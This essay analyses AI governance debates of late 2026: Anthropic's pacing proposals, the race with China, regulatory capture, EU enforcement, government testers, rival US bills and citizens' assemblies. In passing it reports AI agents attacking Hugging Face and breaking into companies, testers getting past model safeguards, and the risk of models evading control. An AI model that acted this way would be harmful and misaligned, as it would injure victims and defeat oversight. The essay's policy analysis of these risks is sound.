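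On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows about audits and disclosure but would depend on others for technical judgements. The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027.

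### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei asked again on November 30, a few weeks after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed five principles for a federal law. One would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026)).

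Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. There is no public evidence that Hassabis's support for pacing affected Google's schedule.

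This delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than either essay, because it gives rivals time to catch up. But outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic is giving up, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and nobody else can confirm when it would otherwise have been ready to start.

### Competition with China

Trump's main argument was that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS", and that slowing down would give China the lead. Amodei shares much of this worry. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

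By Amodei's own estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company had copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China had not, the delay would have used up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would probably shorten the lead by less than its full length, since people and older models could keep working on the next system. But an extra year or two would use up the whole lead unless chip controls held China back or China slowed down as well. Trump's objection is therefore weak against the modest measures but strong against the full slowdown that Amodei thinks would make the biggest difference.

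An agreement with China would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. AI training poses a similar problem, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

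The same article describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a race between two countries. Whether the countries pause depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other country sprints to overtake it, which is what Trump fears. In the model, cutting off the second country's chips doesn't prevent this, but convincing that country that a catastrophe would be very harmful does. This is a reason to share evidence of incidents with China, which Amodei's essay discussed much less than chips. The model can't show how China's leaders see the danger, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated the essay as an attempt to hold China back.

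Trump doesn't seem to regard all cooperation with China as a trap. Later in September, his administration agreed to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is far easier to accept than a limit on training, but it could provide the kind of evidence a later agreement would need.

### Dependence on AI investment

Trump attacked the "conspiracy" against data centres as well as the one against AI, and The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* notes that his administration has bet heavily on them for economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates how much growth depended on that investment, because the United States imports much of the equipment and some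 of the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but a president would still have good reason to worry if he expected the investment to stop.

Slower training would not necessarily stop investment in data centres, because companies have already signed long contracts for computing power. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though they had been volatile since their listing and one day's trading is weak evidence. A slowdown of a year or two could stop that investment, since investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect much better models to use them.

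The investment gives politicians another reason to neglect distant harms, because a slump would hurt a president within months. So the economic argument can be a fair reason to slow down gradually rather than suddenly, and also a reason to discount what the White House says about the risk.

### Whether large firms want rules that shut out rivals

Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had already said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governments should ask whether safety rules served the public or the established firms requesting them, according to From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*.

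Economists call this danger regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, rules can favor a large firm because it can afford lawyers and audits that would bankrupt a small one. According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that a company like Facebook could meet rules more easily than a start-up could.

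The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the argument to Anthropic. It objects that new companies couldn't bear the burden of the proposed rules, and that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The antitrust waiver deserves at least as much suspicion, because it would let rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, which competition law exists to prevent. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and Amodei's answer, in effect, is that a rule needn't bankrupt any company if it binds them all.

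Anthropic also damaged its own case in September, when the press obtained its draft of a federal bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argued that the draft offered too weak a national standard in return. The company replied that any override should be narrow and that it would revise the text.

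Other parts of the proposals do not fit the capture theory well. A waiting period after each frontier model would restrict the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is otherwise scathing about his motives. Anthropic has already seen how such a power can hurt a company, having lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June. A law can also exempt small companies from its strictest requirements, as California's SB 53 does.

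A rule that the public needs can also benefit big companies. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a very hostile account of the campaign for AI regulation, cites the American meatpacking industry. The largest packers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it helped them get back into European markets, and in 1906 they ensured that taxpayers would keep paying for it. Smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. This shows that the big packers benefited from inspection, but not that the country would have been better off without it.

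Vance's suspicion is reasonable, but the accord is an odd response to it. Six large companies, five of which train frontier models, will meet regularly to decide on safety standards, and each will choose its own auditor. If the worry is that incumbents will write the rules, a public agency with its own testers would be safer than an accord that openly lets them do so. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies as much as Vance does, but concludes that lawmakers should regulate them strictly and take advice from independent experts instead.

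Critics also have a fair complaint about false alarms. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that the model now looks primitive. This is a reason to ask for evidence with each new warning. The 2026 warnings had some evidence, since AI agents had already broken into real companies.

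### Politicians who disagreed with Trump

Some politicians had asked for a slowdown before Amodei did. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Malone News reports that on the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill goes much further than anything Amodei has proposed.

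Republicans disagreed. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had co-written a 2025 bill on compulsory testing, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah had objected in late 2025 when Trump moved to stop states from making their own AI rules. DeSantis then proposed AI protections for Floridians, and Cox launched what he called a "pro-human" AI programme. Neither governor thought a strong president was enough protection, but both talked more about children and consumers than about extinction, so they might not support a limit on training.

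Among Democrats, former vice president Kamala Harris called for a slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that included China, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. Her party will control Congress from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), an expert said the midterms had shown that voters were "unhappy about AI". Voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party, and Trump could veto whatever Congress passes. But the election gives his opponents a reason to believe that restraint on AI can win votes, which they had little reason to expect from the research on disaster spending.

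Leaving safety decisions to politicians in September 2026 could have led to a ban, a slowdown, state rules or a voluntary accord, depending on which politicians decided. The result was the accord because Trump, as president, could act without anyone else's agreement.

### Whether Trump gave too little weight to harm

The letter and the essays are evidence that people who build AI don't ignore its dangers, but they don't show that the builders weigh harm as heavily as the public would. Signers didn't have to stop work, and they may be more worried than colleagues who didn't sign. Nearly all the companies also kept training bigger models while their leaders called for restraint.

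Trump seems to be the one who gave too little weight to harm, though the evidence for this is less direct than it may appear. Calling a danger a hoax disputes how likely it is but doesn't show how much he thinks it would matter if it were real. He also approved the June order, so he isn't indifferent to every harm from AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 percentage points, and that a president considers a catastrophe 50 times as bad as a Chinese lead. The president should then choose the slowdown only if it would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 points, because 0.4 × 50 is 20. Two presidents with identical values could make opposite decisions if one expected a cut of five points and the other expected 0.1, and nobody has a measurement that would show which of them was right.

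The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A 10% chance of extinction would be no reason for a slowdown that left it at 10%. Amodei thinks that careful work during the extra time could make the risk very small, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Trump has given no estimate. He can fairly be criticised for that whatever the true risk is, because a president who dismisses a warning from the people closest to the technology should be able to say what he thinks they got wrong. Clayton's report in February will be the administration's next chance to do so.

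## Dividing the decision: the EU code, government testing institutes and citizens' assemblies

Trump could reject a slowdown without estimating the risk because American law doesn't separate measuring an AI model's danger from deciding what to do about it. Other arrangements separate the two, and some also give someone else the power to stop a model. The European Union has the most developed arrangement, with roles for elected politicians, AI researchers, companies and officials.

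### How the EU divides the work

The politicians decided which models to cover and what their developers must do. The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26, so the European rules cover more models, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. That could catch the cheap but dangerous models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047.

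The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from around 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Campaign groups complained that AI companies could attend separate workshops with the drafters.

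Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. For each model, a company that signs agrees to:

1. look for systemic risks, always including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
2. define levels of each risk, usually by what the model can do, and explain which levels it considers acceptable;
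3. test the model, in most cases with help from outside evaluators, and compare the results with those levels, leaving a margin for error;
4. add safeguards, or hold the model back, if the risk isn't acceptable;
5. report all this to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release.

Under the EU code, each company proposes the level of risk it will accept. California's SB 53 similarly has companies write their own safety frameworks, but in Europe officials can challenge a weak one. Starting with the company's proposal is defensible, since the company knows its model best and nobody in 2025 could have written one set of limits that would still make sense for the models of 2027. But two companies can sign the same code and accept quite different risks, so a limit the company proposes protects the public less than one set by someone else would.

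### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

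These powers are only four months old, and a disputed fine would take much longer than that to get through the Commission and the court. For now, the best evidence of how the system performs is which companies accepted the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to prove that it does.

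A recall would have been little use in the worst incident of the summer, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and there was no product to withdraw. The code's reporting deadlines are more relevant to such a case. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare portal. But companies send the code's reports to the AI Office, so victims would still depend on officials or the company to warn them.

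### Government testers without a veto

The Commission can act on what it finds, but the British and American testing bodies mostly can't. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit to their offices can't either.

| Tester | What its staff can see | What they can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Company reports; documents and the model on demand | Recommend a fine, restriction or recall to the Commission |
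| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share, sometimes before release and without safeguards | Publish results; warn ministers and the company |
| US testing centre at the Commerce Department | Models that companies choose to submit | Advise officials |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what an employee can see, including unreleased models | Advise the company; publish what the agreement allows |

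The UK government set up its institute in 2023 and offered salaries and computing power that could attract researchers from AI companies. It has budgeted about £66 million a year for this. Kornbluh contrasts the roughly $10 million a year that the American centre gets with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. A low budget is a serious handicap in this field. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, which also owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

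Voluntary access worked badly at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to such tests at a summit the previous November. Access has since improved. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but that doing so was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A single company could not easily have made this comparison, because companies don't usually give their rivals access to unreleased models.

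However, the institute can't do much about a bad result. It got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, but only Anthropic or another government could take the model offline. Giving the institute a veto would fix this, but companies might then be less willing to show it their unfinished models. The institute would also get the blame for any approved model that caused harm, and might become too cautious, as drug regulators can. One compromise would be to let a minister suspend a model on the institute's advice, and to require that the advice be published. The institute could then remain frank, and voters would know if the minister had ignored its advice.

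The American centre has less independence as well as less money. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The June executive order on voluntary reviews doesn't set a computing threshold, and Mondaq reports that it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count.

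Before the order, Hatheway argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight. That is a little too strong, because a company can choose to fix a flaw that a review finds. But if the results stay secret, voters learn almost nothing from the review and can't tell whether officials ignored a warning.

Once a model is public, testers don't need the company's permission. Kornbluh describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office, whose investigators posed as attackers. In less than 12 hours, each of four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Such tests are useful evidence for a recall, but they can't prevent a release because they happen after it.

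### Evaluators with desks in the company

Embedded evaluators work alongside a company's staff, so they could notice things that a government tester who receives a model for 30 days would probably miss. They might learn that a safety test had been dropped to meet a deadline, or that employees were already relying on a model nobody had finished checking. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press.

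But a company that invites evaluators in can also end their access. Anthropic chose and pays its evaluator Accenture, and it could redact METR's October assessment. A law could make evaluators' access permanent and let them report directly to a regulator. Aviation has had a somewhat similar system for decades, and its failure with the Boeing 737 MAX is a warning for anyone designing one for AI.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some manufacturers to appoint employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw their work. The arrangement was sensible in principle because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials could, and commercial flying had become extremely safe under the system.

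In 2012, a Boeing test pilot using a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's new flight-control software activated by mistake. He found the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators later established that at least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The software contributed to both fatal 737 MAX crashes.

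The employees acting for the FAA knew enough to raise the alarm, but they worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with their work.

Accenture's staff are in a better position than Boeing's engineers were, because they don't depend on Anthropic for promotion. But Accenture could still lose a large contract by annoying Anthropic. So an AI law that relied on embedded evaluators would need to give someone other than the AI company the power to appoint and dismiss them, and require them to tell the regulator about serious dangers before the company had agreed on a response.

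Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside AI companies. The idea comes from federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and from the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. Public examiners would be less dependent on the company, but the record of bank supervision is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

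### Competing bills in Congress

Kelly's examiners would apply a common scale of hazards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define its levels and the safeguards required at each. They would have six months to publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This would give technical officials more power than the EU code does, because they would decide which safeguards were enough instead of reviewing a company's proposal.

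Six months is ambitious, and a hostile administration could miss the deadline. Kornbluh suggests writing default rules into the law that take effect if an agency is late, as Congress has done for hazardous waste. She also notes that the Supreme Court now allows presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. The heads of an expert agency might therefore set standards knowing that a president who wanted different ones could fire them.

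Other proposals divide the decision differently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several, including the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* covers Anthropic's draft.

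| Proposal | Who sets the limit on risk | Who checks | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, if a verifier finds its limit adequate | Private organisations with a government licence | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Federal safety requirements | Testers assigned by the government | The government, in an emergency |
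| Anthropic's draft | Congress: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, by banning superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Nobody would need to, as the law would already forbid it |

The FRONTIER Act would fix an important flaw in SB 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework. Under the federal bill, a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company used the model internally. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that this review would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in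 three years. Other large developers would need only annual audits of whether they were following their frameworks.

The unelected verifiers would therefore have a lot of influence over how much risk is acceptable. They might also compete for clients by being lenient. The bill provides some protection against this by letting the government revoke licences and having Congress's auditor study the market for verifiers every year. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, expects competition to improve their methods, but it still wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

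Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act is closer to his view. According to Kornbluh, testers assigned by the government would check a model before the company released it or used it widely in-house. A company couldn't pick a friendly tester, and testers would have less reason to please it. She adds that developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. But the sponsors have published only an outline, and the text they are still writing could be weaker.

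Anthropic's draft would protect companies best against a repeat of the June order. If an assessment found an imminent risk, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would have to persuade a judge before anyone could suspend the model, and no other federal official could suspend it. The government would therefore have to explain its reasons, which it never did in the case of Fable 5. But the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that was slowly becoming harder to supervise might not meet those conditions until it was too late. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who doubted the legality of the June order, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

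Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the central choice itself. They announced their plan on September 3 and unveiled the legislation on September 23. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Kornbluh calls the bill a ban on recursive self-improvement, but WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence by what systems can do, covering those that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could dominate humans.

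A ban like this settles how much risk is acceptable, but it still depends on researchers to say where the line is. Current models outperform almost everyone at some mathematics and do badly at other tasks, so experts could disagree for years about whether a system "matches" humans. A company might also cross the line during training, before any test had shown it. A ban on AI systems designing their successors would be easier to define, although inspectors would struggle to distinguish this from engineers using an AI assistant.

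An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have postponed that choice until there was more evidence. The bill, which has not become law, proposed a federal testing programme to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for deciding how to regulate. This clearly divides the work between officials, who measure, and politicians, who choose, but it works only if politicians act on the results before the systems change again.

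That seems optimistic given how slowly Congress has moved. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and possibly a floor vote in December. He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so the delay isn't due to ignorance of the subject on his part. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

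Senator Maria Cantwell could then return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out her plan, under which federal experts would write the standards. Government and independent testers would check models continuously, and auditors would confirm before release that a developer met the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

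In July, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California still has no such requirement. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of such state laws for three years, while the SAFE AI Act would let states go further. Overriding the laws now would deprive Congress of useful evidence about whether audits work.

### Standards that nobody can measure yet

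Nearly all of these plans assume that someone can measure how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". The same problem would affect the rival bills. Without an accepted test, an auditor can confirm that a company did what it promised but can't say much about whether the model is safe.

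The companies want a large part in developing the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, as Austin reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the brokers' body and can overrule it, but Austin points out that the AI body would have no such overseer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also proposed a standards body, which would update its tests every quarter. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and he suggested this could later become compulsory (Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*).

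On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that a company should have to prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to cross an agreed limit. They believed that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They did not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

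OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, as the main measure, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one company. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If society set a limit using this measure, it would have to trust the companies to report reaching it.

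### What the public prefers

OpenAI didn't explain how society would make the decision. Surveys are the cheapest way to find out what people want, and in polls Americans favour more restraint than their government has shown. In a Wall Street Journal poll cited by Austin, 57% of respondents favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

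In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

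Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). They also preferred government control to company control, but by only about a quarter as much. The public therefore seems to care more about what the rules are for than about who runs them, which gives only weak support to politicians who claim that people want them in charge.

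People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation. Brazilians slightly preferred companies to regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulation where the state seems less capable of governing a complex technology. If so, a government that invests in competent testers might gain public support for making the decision itself.

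People with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs put less emphasis on safety than others did, but favoured government control more strongly. Politicians and AI researchers mostly belong to this group. An assembly of either might therefore accept more risk than the wider public, although the experiment didn't study politicians or researchers directly.

It also didn't cover the release of frontier models, only proposals about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. For AI in workplaces, people had no clear preference between governments and companies. Nobody had to choose between politicians and researchers. "Government" could mean a president, a parliament or a laboratory staffed by civil servants, and someone who trusted one of these might well distrust the others.

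### A citizens' assembly on AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly on AI in the magazine *Noema* in September 2026. Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly at random from the public, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Cambridge's review board worked in a similar way in 1976, but the city manager chose its members.

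In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argued that elections favour people who are unusually ambitious, confident and well connected, and that a random sample of citizens represents everyone else better. Its members also don't have to raise campaign money or win re-election, so they lose nothing by recommending a precaution that voters will never notice.

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), she had made the bolder argument that a large and varied group can reach better decisions than a small group of cleverer people. She relied partly on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the result follows mostly from those conditions and that we can learn little from it about real groups. The theorem also assumes that people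 can recognise the best answer once somebody finds it. That assumption is a poor fit for questions of acceptable risk, which may have no single right answer. The case for an assembly on AI is therefore stronger if it rests on fair representation than if it rests on the claim that large groups make better decisions.

Citizens' assemblies are too slow to judge each model release, but they could set limits in advance for testers to apply. Ireland's assembly on abortion met over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, and the referendum followed in May 2018. Google released four frontier models within about six weeks this autumn. An assembly might decide, for example, that no company should release a model that is highly capable at hacking if skilled testers could get past its safeguards within two days. Members wouldn't need to know how to bypass safeguards themselves, and the UK AI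 Security Institute already measures something similar. The assembly could meet again every year or so as the models changed.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Assembly members would learn about AI from witnesses, and whoever chose the witnesses could influence the result, as a governor can by choosing the experts on a panel. Letting AI researchers with opposing views choose some of the witnesses would help. Some of the best evidence is also secret, because publishing it would reveal a company's methods or help an attacker. An assembly that heard only public evidence might set its limits without knowing what the newest models could do.

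In Ireland, 64% of the members of a citizens' assembly voted for allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters later supported repealing the constitutional ban. Politicians had expected the public to be more conservative, so the assembly reflected public opinion better than they did. But even an assembly that reasons well may have no effect. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals after nine months. Macron rejected three at once, and his government weakened many of the others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

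Making the recommendations binding would prevent this, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont gave a strong argument against doing so in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members change their minds as they learn, so by the end they may no longer think like the people they were selected to resemble. Everyone else would have to obey conclusions from a discussion they took no part in, and couldn't vote the members out. This is close to Estlund's objection to experts, since a well-informed group would again claim authority because it had thought harder.

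A parliament could instead commit in advance to debate and vote on an assembly's limit within, say, three months, and to publish its reasons if it chose a different one. The assembly would then have real influence, and voters could still remove the people who made the final decision.
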